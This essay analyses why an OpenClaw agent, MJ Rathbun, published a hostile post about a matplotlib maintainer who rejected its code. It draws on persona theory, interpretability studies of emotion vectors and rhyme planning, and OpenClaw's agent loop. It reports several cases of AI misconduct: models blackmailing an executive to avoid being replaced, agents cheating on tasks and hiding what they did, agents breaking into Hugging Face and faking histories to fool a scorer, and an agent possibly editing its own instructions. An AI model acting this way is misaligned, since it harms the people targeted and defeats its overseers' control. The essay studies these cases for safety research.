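| Extra training | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens in which an assistant resists similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with replies that also discuss ethics and values | 3% |
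| The same approach with about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The last row supports the persona account best. In those examples a human faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, yet training on them changed what the model did when it faced a dilemma itself. A model that had only memorised the right answer to each temptation would have gained little from these examples. The training must have changed something more general, which can reasonably be described as the character becoming more principled.

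According to Anthropic, no Claude model from Claude Haiku 4.5 onward has blackmailed anyone in this test. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence of better character, because Anthropic had trained that model and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than later models in very different situations.

Fiction about AI also suggests a second character that the take-down's author could be modeled on, besides the aggrieved programmer who has seemed most likely so far. Science fiction often features a capable machine that people turn away for being a machine, and Shambaugh had closed the request because the task was for humans. The agent's later plan to "build a case for AI contributor rights" sounds more like this machine than the programmer.

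Changing one sentence in the rejection would help separate the two. In half the runs, the maintainer would reserve the task for human contributors, and in the other half for students. If the attacks depended on the wronged machine, they should become much rarer when the task is reserved for students.

Training data may also contain more and more real examples. *LLMs roleplay characters* notes that the first chatbots had no text about the character they were supposed to play, whereas newer models can learn from a large amount of writing about how language models behave, which now includes writing about MJ Rathbun.

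### Could a character explain anything?

An explanation that would have worked equally well for either outcome doesn't explain much. One could say that the agent attacked Shambaugh because it was playing an offended contributor, but if it had thanked him, one could have said that it was playing a gracious one.

A commenter under *The persona selection model* pointed out that most people who write insecure code are careless and well-meaning. If the training in the insecure-code experiment had left the model friendly, supporters of the persona account could have said that it was now playing an incompetent but decent programmer. The commenter wanted supporters to make surprising predictions in advance, because it is too easy to fit a story to a known result.

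The reply was to compare the model with itself before the training. The account predicts an increase in malice, even if most of the model's answers remain harmless. Suppose that 1% of the characters a model might play are malicious, and that these are five times as likely as the others to write this kind of code. After the training, about 5% of the characters would be malicious, nearly five times as many as before, though any particular author would still more likely be careless than malicious. This matches the reply's description of the results, in which broadly malicious behaviour is rare but more frequent than in the original model.

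The commenter also thought the code examples looked like ordinary sloppiness, but the replier disagreed. In the data, a user supplies an unfinished program and the model fills in a few lines, which always contain a security hole. The replier estimated that about a sixth of the examples give everyone full access to a file for no reason.

The comparison can test whether the account gets the direction of the change right, but not the size, because nobody knows what share of characters are malicious or how they write code. The archaic bird names are more convincing for this reason. The commenter conceded that explaining the opposite result would be a stretch, because it would require a large group of modern people who use old bird names for fun.

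The experiments with stories come closer to what the commenter asked for. Kutasov and colleagues had a hypothesis about the characters learned in pretraining, used it to choose an intervention that didn't mention blackmail, and found less blackmail. Researchers can also measure traits separately from the behaviour they are supposed to explain. *The Assistant Axis*, for example, finds an internal measure of how far a model has moved from its usual character and reports that this measure predicts harmful or bizarre behaviour.

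People inferred MJ Rathbun's character from the post, so that character has to explain other behavior too. If the soul document had produced a combative programmer, the agent should also have been blunt in its replies to other maintainers, including those it wrote before Shambaugh closed the request. Readers who don't know the story could rate the hostility of those replies and compare it with that of replies by OpenClaw agents using the default soul document.

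The researchers would have to state the expected result beforehand. Otherwise, if the other replies were polite, a defender of the persona account could say that the context had brought out a different character each time. The replies may still be available, because Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the agent's account as a public record.

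## What the network computes while it writes

Only the agent's text is available, and it can't show whether the network settled on an attack before the first sentence or drifted into one word by word. Researchers who have a model's weights can investigate this by recording the numbers the network computes between reading a context and picking a token, then changing some of them to see how the output changes. The model behind MJ Rathbun is still unidentified, but experiments on other models have tested whether a next-token predictor can prepare for words it hasn't written yet, and whether anything inside it works like a mood.

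### Reading a concept from the numbers

Activations are the numbers a network computes from one context. Each token has its own list of them, and each layer adds to the numbers in that list. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers per token. One part of each layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other main part works on each token separately.

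A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning, because networks represent more concepts than they have numbers. Many concepts correspond to a direction instead, which is a particular combination of all the numbers. The simplest way to find a direction is to compare averages:

direction = average activations on texts with the concept − average activations on texts without it

If a network had two activations per token, and they averaged (4, 1) on angry texts and (1, 2) on other texts, the direction for anger would be the difference, (3, −1). To measure how far a new token's activations point in that direction, you multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the products. Activations of (5, 0) give a reading of 15, and activations of (0, 3) give −3.

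Researchers can also train a small program, called a probe, to predict a fact from the network's activations, such as which word a line of verse will end on.

### Why a reading is not enough

A successful probe shows that the information is present at that point in the network, but the network may never use it. For instance, many activations after a rejection will differ from those after an acceptance, and a probe could detect this difference even if the next words didn't depend on it.

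To find out what the network uses, researchers have to intervene. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model writes:

new activations = old activations + strength × direction

Steering the invented network towards anger at a strength of 0.5 changes (1, 2) to (2.5, 1.5). A negative strength steers it away from anger. Patching, another kind of intervention, copies in activations from a run on a different context. If the output then changes as predicted, the activations at that place influence what the model writes.

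*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could have worked out Texas first. The researchers found an internal pattern for Texas and replaced it with one for California, taken from a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step affected the answer, although the model also had a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

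Finding such steps requires a more elaborate method than comparing averages. Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for part of the network, built from 30 million features, which are patterns that are mostly inactive and often have a recognisable meaning. They then traced which features increased or decreased the activity of others in producing a word. Because the trace describes the substitute, they tested the trace's predictions by changing the original model.

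The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those traces cover only a small fraction of what the model does. The substitute also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one earlier word and not another.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

In the main rhyming example from Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the first line of a couplet ends with "had to grab it" and Claude continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected Claude to improvise, writing a plausible line and looking for a rhyme only when it reached the end.

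These features affected the rest of the line as well as its last word. With "rabbit" suppressed, Claude dropped the comparison that had led up to it and wrote about "a powerful habit". The researchers also injected a feature for "green", which doesn't rhyme, and Claude wrote a line that led to that word. The injection worked only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, lines ended with the injected word, either "rabbit" or "green", 70% of the time. One injection of "rabbit" produced "Soft and slow like a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

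The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed plans in the other poems, or Claude may sometimes write without planning words ahead.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, object that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model. They tested 23 open models, with 1 to 32 billion weights, using a simple form of steering. To change a rhyme from "sick" to "pain", for example, they took the difference between the model's average activations at the end of lines with each rhyme, and added 1.5 times that difference to the activations at a single token of a new poem. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed without steering.

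The words before the rhyme are better evidence of planning than the rhyme itself. Maar and colleagues took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had the model fill in the missing word. It produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words must have been leading up to it. Lines written under steering led up to the new rhyme about as well.

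A similar effect appeared in all 23 models when they answered ordinary questions. Steering a model from the answer "eye" towards "heart" made it more likely to write "a" and less likely to write "an" before the noun.

Models differ in where they keep the information about the rhyme. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used both probes and patching at the line break, and the two methods gave different answers:

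| Model | Could researchers read the coming rhyme at the line break? | Did changing the activations there change the rhyme? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Lindsey and colleagues) | In about half of the poems | Usually |
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | In up to 63% of samples |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | Almost never |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | Almost never |

If Ma and Rui had relied on probes, they would have concluded that all three of their models used a plan at the line break. Even the 63% is uncertain, because it comes from only five pairs of prompts, and the rate for single pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. Size alone can't explain the difference between the models, since the Llama model is much larger than the Gemma one.

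The other models keep using the rhyming word at the end of the first line as they write the second. This makes the results of Maar and colleagues harder to interpret, because steering at that word is a lot like replacing "sick" with "pain". A model could respond by using the altered word each time it writes a new one, without storing a choice of final word. But steering still changes the middle of the second line, so even such a model takes the rhyme into account before it reaches the end. Whether this counts as a plan depends partly on how much of the ending a plan has to include.

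The smallest models may select a rhyme only just before writing it. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's finding on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one poem, an injection raised the probability of "around" from about 5 in 100 million to 46%, but only at the last token before the rhyme. According to a correction from July 2026, the same injection at the line break had no effect in these models.

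### How far ahead models look

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) also makes a theoretical case that next-token predictors should be short-sighted. It begins with the common objection that errors accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a text of 200 tokens has about an 87% chance of containing at least one error. Bachmann and Nagarajan consider this objection superficial, because the model may have learned a good plan and made a mistake only in carrying it out.

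Their more serious objection is that training may never teach the model to look ahead. They demonstrate this with a task like reading a map. Several roads lead out from one town, and none of them branch. The prompt lists the road sections in random order, then names the start and the destination, and the model has to write out the route.

For example, one road might run from Start through A and B to Goal, and another from Start through C and D to E. The correct answer is Start, A, B, Goal. Choosing A is the only difficult step, because the model has to follow each road to its end or work backwards from Goal. After that, it just has to find the section that begins at A, then the one that begins at B.

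In training, the model sees the correct answer up to the token it has to predict, so it learns to get nearly every token right by looking up the next section. After that, it learns nothing from the later tokens about finding the whole route, and the first step alone is too hard to learn from. Both kinds of network that Bachmann and Nagarajan trained failed on new maps of the same type. Training a model to predict several tokens at once, without showing it the correct earlier ones, solved the problem in some settings.

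This shows that next-token training can fail to produce look-ahead, even on an easy task, but not that it always fails. These networks learned from one artificial task, whereas ordinary text contains many sentences whose middle depends on how the writer meant to end them. Training also adjusts the computation at one token to help with later tokens, because later tokens use it through attention. Information about a rhyme at a line break can therefore reduce the loss several words later, even though the loss is calculated one token at a time.

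Most text may involve little planning of exact words. Ma and Rui trained probes on text from a general corpus and found that they got worse the further ahead they had to predict. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guesses based on overall word frequency. They did far better in couplets, where the rhyme came on average about eight tokens after the line break. Rhyme may be unusual, because it makes one distant word both important and fairly easy to predict.

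A probe for exact words would also miss vaguer preparation. A model's activations could encode that the coming text will be hostile without encoding its eighth word.

A model that picks one token at a time can still prepare for later ones. But the clearest examples span about a line of verse, and the take-down was about 1,100 words long. No experiment has found a hidden plan for a text of that length. An agent may not need one, because it can write an outline into its context and continue from it as it would from any other text.

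### Directions for character traits

Researchers have also looked for directions that correspond to a persona's traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a method by Chen and colleagues that needs only a plain-language description of a trait. An automated process turns the description into two contrasting groups of activations, and the persona vector is the difference between their averages.

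A persona vector can measure a trait while the model writes, or steer the model towards it. Steering with a negative strength suppresses the trait, which may help if training on new material has accidentally changed the model's character. Other researchers have built ten such vectors, one for each end of the five personality traits that psychologists commonly measure, and combined them by addition.

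This method could help show whether a line in the soul document works as an instruction or as evidence about the author. With the right model, researchers could measure activation along a "combative" direction with and without the line "Don't stand down". If the line works as evidence of a combative author, adding it should raise the activation even while the agent writes a routine bug report. If it works only as an instruction, adding it should raise the activation mainly when someone challenges the agent.

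### Finding 171 emotion patterns

In April 2026 Anthropic published a much larger study of directions for emotions, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026). The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each emotion, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 stories in which a character experiences it, 12 on each of 100 topics.

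They then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They subtracted the average across emotions from the average for each emotion, and also removed the patterns that varied most in emotionally neutral conversations, since these probably reflected something other than emotion. They call each result an emotion vector.

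In one test, a user claims to have taken some amount of Tylenol, a painkiller. The messages are identical except for the dose, which ranges from safe to lethal. As the dose rises, the reading for "afraid" rises and the reading for "calm" falls, and the choice of words can't explain this.

To test whether the vectors affect decisions, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, then used its choices to rate each activity the way chess players are rated. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, putting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (−0.74). Steering with "blissful" while the model read an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points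 on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303.

The vectors follow whatever emotion is relevant to the words at hand, and don't seem to record a lasting mood. If Claude writes a story about a frightened child, they track the child's fear. The model can still keep track of an earlier emotion, because attention gives it access to the tokens where that emotion's vector was active.

The tone of a reply seems to be partly settled before the reply begins. Emotion readings taken just before Claude's first word had a correlation of 0.87 with readings over the next 20 tokens, compared with 0.59 for readings taken at the end of the user's message. This fits the idea that a model's hostile tone can be set before it writes a hostile sentence. But the result comes from eight mostly gentle prompts, and a correlation doesn't show that the early pattern produced the tone.

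### Steering towards blackmail

The study's best-known experiment uses a version of the blackmail test in which the executive with the affair plans to replace the model. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a baseline blackmail rate of 22% across a set of such scenarios. The released version rarely resorts to blackmail.

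The "desperate" vector became active as the model read the executive's pleading emails. It became active again and spiked when the model reasoned about how little time it had left and decided on blackmail. Steering experiments then tested whether such patterns could change the outcome. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) gives the figures of 72% and 0%.

| Steering | Result |
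|---|---|
| None | 22% blackmail |
| More desperation and less calm | 72% blackmail |
| The opposite direction | 0% blackmail |
| Less nervousness | More blackmail |
| Moderate anger | More blackmail |
| Strong anger | The model tells the whole company about the affair |

The last row is the most useful for understanding the take-down. By exposing the affair, the model loses the leverage it would need to avoid replacement. An anger pattern can therefore make an agent worse at getting what it is supposed to want. The take-down didn't help get the code accepted either, and most people would have expected it to hurt the code's chances. An account in which the agent chose to write the post to get the code accepted has to explain why it chose such an unpromising method, a problem that an explanation based on something like anger avoids.

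However, the tone of a text doesn't reliably show which patterns were active. On programming tasks that the model could not solve honestly, steering it towards desperation or away from calm made it cheat more. Steering away from calm also produced outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT.", but the model's reasoning sometimes looked composed and methodical when it was steered towards desperation. So the indignation in the take-down doesn't establish that an anger pattern was active when the model wrote it.

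*Gemotions*, an informal online replication on another company's model, Gemma4-31B, found much smaller effects. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive 86% of the time. Adding desperation raised the rate to 89%, removing calm raised it to 91%, and adding calm lowered it to 82%. All three changes are in the expected direction. But if each condition had 100 runs, even the gap between 82% and 91% would fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The high baseline also left little room for an increase.

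### Emotions, situations or vocabulary

There is some doubt about what the vectors measure. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tests whether a much simpler technique could find the same emotions, using static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers regardless of context. Averaging the word vectors across a story picked the right emotion from twelve options 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing. The stories never named the emotion, but a story about a desperate man contains many words that often occur near "desperate".

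The test used new stories because Anthropic had not released its own. It shows that being able to read an emotion from activations is weak evidence that the network represents the emotion as a concept. The painkiller test is harder to explain with an average of word vectors, since changing one number has little effect on the average. Word vectors also don't explain why steering changes the rate of blackmail.

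*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) accepts that steering works but proposes a different reason. The network may represent situations, such as an agent running out of options, and "desperate" may be the word people use for that situation. Steering with the vector would then change how the model represents its circumstances, and the model would continue as texts about such circumstances usually do. This is a form of the pattern-completion account that refers to the network's internal state.

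Peiris draws on Anthropic's published tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one set of tests, positive emotion vectors made the model more likely to take destructive actions, and negative ones made it deliberate before acting. A persona vector for perfectionism also made it more careful, although perfectionism isn't an emotion. In other tests, the desperation reading rose before the model cheated on a task. Peiris argues that a theory of situations explains all of these results, while a theory of emotions needs a separate explanation for each.

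Some of Peiris's argument is weaker. Peiris finds it anomalous that the vector for "satisfied" rose as the model presented an incorrect proof, but people are often satisfied with incorrect proofs. The different effects of different negative emotions are also unsurprising, since fear and desperation affect people differently. And "the situation changed" can be as flexible an explanation as "the emotion changed".

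Peiris proposes a test that could tell the two apart. In some episodes Mythos Preview hid what it had done, for example with code that erased itself. Anthropic published readings of features for concealment and strategic manipulation from these episodes, but no emotion readings. If the emotion vectors stayed flat while those features were strongly active, the emotions would be missing something important.

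Goldenberg and Gross, who study emotion in people, object to the term "functional emotions", which Anthropic uses for these patterns and their effects. In their view, an emotion does more than affect the next response. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. They see no sign of such broad, lasting changes in Claude and think the vectors are better described as learned representations of emotional concepts.

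Goldenberg and Gross may be too confident that nothing like narrowed attention occurs. Attention inside a network differs from attention in a person, but it depends on the activations, and Jacopin found that steering a rhyme redirected attention slightly. Researchers could test whether desperation has a similar effect in Claude. Goldenberg and Gross say that evidence of lasting changes across several parts of the system would persuade them.

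None of these experiments measures feeling, and Anthropic says it does not claim that Claude feels anything. A network that predicts what angry people write needs some representation of anger whether or not it feels any. Even if researchers found that an anger-like pattern caused the take-down, that would not be evidence that the model felt anger.

### From what can happen to what did

Steering shows that a pattern can cause a behaviour. It is much weaker evidence that the pattern did so in an ordinary run, because steering can push a network into states it never reaches by itself. In the preference test, Sofroniew and colleagues added vectors half as long as the model's typical activations. Lindsey and colleagues had to apply a pattern at six times its natural strength to make Claude give a synonym when prompted for an antonym.

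The 22% baseline has the same problem, because raising the rate to 72% by adding desperation doesn't show that desperation caused the original 22%. A more direct test would use only the runs in which the model was about to blackmail somebody. Researchers would lower the desperation reading to its level during routine emails, change nothing else, and count how many of these runs still ended in blackmail.

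Laboratories also mostly study their own systems. Outsiders can't repeat the rhyme or emotion experiments on Claude because Anthropic doesn't release its weights. They can examine open models, but these have given partly different results. Most showed no effect at the line break, and steering was much weaker in Gemma4-31B, so an unknown model may not work like Claude.

Asking the model for an explanation doesn't solve the problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the sum along one path and working out the last digit along another. When asked how it got 95, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. A model learns to explain arithmetic from people's explanations, and it learns to do arithmetic separately. The agent's report on its "Counterattack" may have a similarly loose connection to whatever produced the post.

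No analysis of this kind exists for the post about Shambaugh. If the model is open and the operator still has the full context, patching would be a good place to start. Researchers would write a second context in which Shambaugh accepts the code, run the model on it, and copy the resulting activations into the original run at the last token before the post begins. If the posts became friendly, the network's state at that point largely determined the tone. If they stayed hostile, the model must have kept drawing on the rejection as it wrote, just as most of the open models keep drawing on the rhyming word.

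## From writing a post to publishing it

Whatever happened inside the network, its output was only text. The take-down reached the web because OpenClaw, a program whose code is public, ran some of that text as commands. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) installed OpenClaw on a test machine, gave it a series of tasks, and compared the disk before and after each one to see which files had changed. Judging by its number, their version (2026.2.2-3) was released about a week before the incident, so MJ Rathbun probably ran on something very similar.

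### How OpenClaw runs a model in a loop

At the centre of OpenClaw is the gateway, a program that runs all the time and waits for something to happen, such as a message from the operator or a timer going off. Each event starts a run:

1. OpenClaw assembles the context from the soul document, several other files about the agent and its tools, a file of long-term memories, and the session so far.
2. The model writes. Its output can include reasoning, a message to the operator, and a request to run a command, edit a file or open a web page.
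3. OpenClaw carries out the request and adds the result to the context.
4. The model writes again. The run ends when it stops requesting actions.

The model receives much of the agent's past only in shortened form. The agent has instructions to read its two most recent daily notes at the start of a session. When a session grows too long, a summary replaces the older part. So by the third day of MJ Rathbun's activity, the model may have had only notes and summaries about the first day.

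Timers let the agent act when nobody is at the keyboard. It can schedule jobs for set times and has a "heartbeat", a short run in which it works through a list of regular tasks. ClawDocs' *day 3 automation*, a third-party guide, says the heartbeat is on by default and runs every 30 minutes. If MJ Rathbun's operator kept those settings, the 59 hours of activity would include about 118 heartbeats, and the take-down appeared around the sixteenth heartbeat.

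### From the rejection to the post

The public record covers some of the steps between the rejection and the post, and the way OpenClaw works suggests the rest.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| The agent sets reminders to check mentions and answer issues | The operator's statement |
| Shambaugh closes the request and gives a reason | Public |
| A timer starts a run, and a command brings the rejection into the context | Inferred |
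| The agent tells the operator, who replies that it should answer by itself | Inferred from the operator's account of their usual replies |
| The agent looks up Shambaugh and his past changes | The agent's report and the post itself |
| It saves the post in its website's folders | The agent's report |
| It uploads the files, and the post appears on the website | The upload is inferred, the post is public |
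| It comments on the closed request with a link to the post | Public |

I would most like to see the fourth row confirmed. Shambaugh quotes examples of the operator's usual messages, including "respond how you want". If the agent had received a message like that just before it wrote the post, the operator would have contributed to the attack without ordering it.

Gruber and Hilgert suggest sorting an agent's actions into those the user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those it started on its own, and those nobody can classify. If the operator's statement is accurate, the take-down fits the second group best. A blog post in response to a rejection is one way to follow both "Blog frequently" and "respond how you want", though neither is a request for an attack.

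Publishing the post needs little explanation. According to Shambaugh, the agent used GitHub's command-line tool for its blog posts, comments and code, so publishing a post was much like submitting code. The agent also normally reported to its operator through the blog, so it was likely to write a post after an eventful day.

Rathbun's report on the incident treats publication as a technical chore. The agent had confused two ways of organising a website, so it saved the post in two folders "for compatibility". When a person publishes an angry draft, we usually assume they reconsidered it first and decided to go ahead. No public evidence suggests the agent had a separate step for reconsidering the post.

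Gruber and Hilgert describe an approval manager in OpenClaw that can hold risky commands until a person allows them. Either the operator didn't use it for these commands, or they approved the upload, which would contradict their statement. The operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's private data but not Shambaugh.

### What the loop adds to prediction

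Each step in the loop is still ordinary next-token prediction. But a loop gives a rare output many chances to occur, and it lets one output affect the context for the next.

In the earlier example of a well-trained model, a rejection led to an attack 0.8% of the time, so a developer who tested the model on a single rejection would almost certainly see no attack. But an agent that submits code around the clock can collect a lot of rejections. If it got 100, each with the same independent risk, the chance of at least one attack would be 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%.

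The risks aren't really independent, because the agent's actions change what it reads later. Its report listed a possible appeal to the other matplotlib maintainers as a next step. If the agent saved plans like this in its notes, a later run would begin with the dispute already under way. A resentful note can stay in a memory file for weeks, so the agent could seem to be in a lasting mood even if nothing inside the network records one.

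Small random differences can also persist. Gruber and Hilgert found that when they asked OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited the heartbeat's list of tasks. A scheduled job runs at its set time, while a line in the heartbeat list may return to the context every half hour. They couldn't make the agent behave identically twice, even when they held fixed everything they could control.

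### An agent that edits its own instructions

An agent's most lasting changes are the edits it makes to its soul document, because that file goes into every later context. Shambaugh describes one possible history of MJ Rathbun's file as a random walk in which the agent's edits gradually made it more combative.

Suppose an agent edits its file 20 times, and each edit makes the file one notch more or less combative. If both directions are equally likely, the file will end up at least four notches more combative than it started 25% of the time, by chance. If each edit has a 60% chance of going in the combative direction, this happens 60% of the time. Across many agents, this slight leaning would more than double the number of files that become this combative, but we couldn't tell from one such file whether its agent had any leaning.

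Each edit affects the next one. A model that has just read "Don't stand down" may be less likely to soften the file than one that has read the default version. Outside material can also start this process, and MJ Rathbun had spent time on Moltbook early on.

Not every agent rewrites itself this way. The Hugging Face post *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* describes another user's OpenClaw agent, whose soul document was mostly the default, with a short section about things it had learned. When the user asked why it hadn't changed more, the agent replied that it lacked the experience "to rewrite the foundational stuff yet". This is only one agent, and its explanation may not be the real reason, but it shows that an agent allowed to edit the file doesn't always change it drastically.

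MJ Rathbun's file also requires the agent to tell the user if it changes the file. If the agent added the lines about standing down and free speech, it either broke this rule or sent a message that the operator missed or forgot. If the operator added them, it was in the operator's interest to claim not to know when they appeared.

### Whether written reasoning shows the cause

Many models write out reasoning before they act, and OpenClaw saves whatever reasoning it receives. Gruber and Hilgert call these passages the closest available approximation to an agent's intent. If the reasoning MJ Rathbun wrote before its take-down post survived, it might seem to settle why the agent attacked.

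The first difficulty is that the saved text may not be the model's full reasoning. The providers of Claude and Gemini return summaries, along with an encrypted version that the user can't read. Gruber and Hilgert still found Gemini 2.5 Flash's summaries insightful and comprehensive. They also cite work by Michelet and colleagues (2026) in which access to a model's full reasoning helped investigators interpret and check its answers.

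Full reasoning can also leave out the real cause. Researchers can test this by adding a cue to a question, such as a remark that favours one answer. If the model switches to that answer but its reasoning never mentions the remark, it has omitted something that affected the result. Gruber and Hilgert report that reasoning models frequently fail to mention the cues that shaped their answers, citing two 2025 studies, one by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic and one by Arcuschin and colleagues.

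For the take-down, such a cue could be a line in the soul document or the operator's latest message. The agent might discuss only Shambaugh's supposed hypocrisy in its reasoning, even if it would have written a polite post without "Don't stand down" in its context. Its failure to mention a possible cause is therefore weak evidence that the cause had no effect.

Written reasoning can still affect what an agent does, because it joins the context like everything else the model writes. In an AI-assisted essay for his newsletter, Venkatesh Rao compares it to a mathematician's note on scratch paper, which is a product of thinking and then helps with later thinking.

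To test whether an agent's written reasoning affects its later actions, Rao proposes changing the reasoning while keeping everything else as similar as possible. If the actions change, the reasoning was part of the cause. If the agent would do the same things with its reasoning replaced by "working on it", the reasoning didn't affect what it did.

### Reasoning that is influential and false

Rao also points out that reasoning can affect an agent's actions and still be wrong about the facts. He compares this to Isaac Asimov's story "Reason", in which a robot runs a power station perfectly because it believes the energy converter is a god.

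His real example is an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a board that they weren't supposed to have. They had already worked out how to generate answers that the test would accept, but they came to believe, wrongly, that the scoring program would read their histories and reject any answer they hadn't obtained in the intended way. Large groups of agents then worked on making their histories look legitimate.

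Rao also describes an agent that had recognised that attacking Hugging Face would be unauthorised. When another agent posted "GO" with a deadline, the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Rao considers this powerful evidence that language affected the agents' behaviour. I think it shows less about reasoning, because the message came from another agent. At most, it shows that a message can change what an agent does. The agent might also have gone ahead anyway, and nobody reran the situation without the message.

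We could apply Rao's test to the take-down if we had the model and the context. Suppose the agent's reasoning before the post included a plan to "research the target", the label it later used in its report. We would replace this plan with one to find out why the project reserves some tasks for people, then let the agent continue. If 40% of the original runs ended in an attack and only 5% of the altered ones did, the plan helped cause the attack.

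But this wouldn't show that the agent's stated reason was the true one. The agent wrote that Shambaugh had rejected valid code because he felt threatened by AI. To test whether that was why it attacked him, researchers have to change the rejection. They could restore the original plan, rewrite the rejection so that it politely points out a real bug, and repeat the runs. If the agent attacked just as often but with a different accusation, its complaint about prejudice would be a poor explanation of the attack.

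### The apology and later explanations

After the take-down, the agent wrote about its own conduct at least three times, and its account changed each time.

| Text | The agent's view of its conduct | What it was responding to |
|---|---|---|
| Report on the incident | It was resisting a maintainer who was protecting his ego | The rejection |
| Apology | It had been "personal and unfair" | Criticism of the post |
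| Later comment on GitHub | It could only act within the parameters it was given | An argument about who was responsible |

Each account suits the discussion it appears in. People also explain themselves differently to different audiences, so the differences don't prove that the agent had no reasons. But the three texts can't all be accurate accounts of why it attacked, and we have no independent way to choose between them.

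The apology contains the least explanation. The copy in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* has sections on what happened, what the agent learned and what it would do next, much like the agent's ordinary work posts. The agent writes that it should have asked for clarification instead of escalating, but it never says why it escalated.

The apology's wording contains a clue to its source. The agent writes that maintainers set limits for good reasons: "review burden, community goals, and trust". Shambaugh had listed "review burden, trust, communication, and community health" in a reply to the agent on the closed request. These are common concerns in open-source projects, so the overlap could be a coincidence. But the agent was taking part in that discussion, and the simplest explanation is that Shambaugh's reply was in its context when it wrote the apology.

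If so, Shambaugh's reply helps explain how an apology could follow two hostile posts. The reply was long and patient, and it added reasons to the context that the agent could repeat. The operator's advice to be more professional may have contributed too. We can't tell from this whether the agent had understood those reasons in a way that would affect its later behaviour.

Rao's test could help with that. Researchers would show the agent a new rejection twice, once with the apology in its notes and once without. If the agent attacked less often with the apology there, the apology affected its behavior. Shambaugh notes that the agent attacked nobody else, but this is weaker evidence because by then it also had the operator's guidance.

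The later comment is even less reliable. Shambaugh quotes the agent arguing that an operator can't correct an agent the way a boss can correct an employee. The argument is coherent, but it comes from the comment in which the agent seemed to name itself as its own operator. The agent also published a copy of its soul document that matches the operator's except that it lacks the last several lines, including the final one, which invites the agent to update the file. The omission could be an ordinary copying error, but it means the agent didn't fully reproduce even its own instructions.

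### What the logs could settle

An OpenClaw installation normally stores far better evidence than the agent's blog provides. The most useful records are the session transcripts, which contain messages, saved reasoning, commands and results, most of them timestamped. An investigator could use these and a few other files to answer several questions that the public record leaves unanswered.

| Question | Where to look |
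|---|---|
| Which model wrote the post? | Session records, which note the model and any change during the session |
| Did the operator order the attack? | Messages in the transcript before the post |
| Did the operator's advice come before the apology? | The times of both in the transcript |
| Did a scheduled job start the run that led to the post? | The history of scheduled jobs |
| Who wrote "Don't stand down"? | File edits in the transcript |

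When an agent edits a file with its own tools, the transcript records the change. If "Don't stand down" appeared in the file but the transcript shows no matching edit by the agent, the operator probably typed it.

When an agent starts a helper agent and sends it instructions, the helper's transcript labels them as coming from a "user". An investigator who found an order to attack Shambaugh under that label would have to check whether a person had sent it. For some channels, such as Telegram, the transcript includes the sender's name and number.

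An operator could also alter the transcripts before handing them over. A second set of logs would help expose this, since a command that appears there but not in the transcripts is a sign of tampering. But OpenClaw deletes any of these logs older than 24 hours when it starts up. The operator waited six days to come forward, so this check may already have been impossible.

A model used to read the logs might accept the agent's own account of events. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used AI agents to analyse the Hugging Face incident because people could not have read all the material in time. According to Rao, METR found that the analysing model would often "uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent it was studying. A model that read MJ Rathbun's transcripts might likewise conclude that Shambaugh had been gatekeeping.

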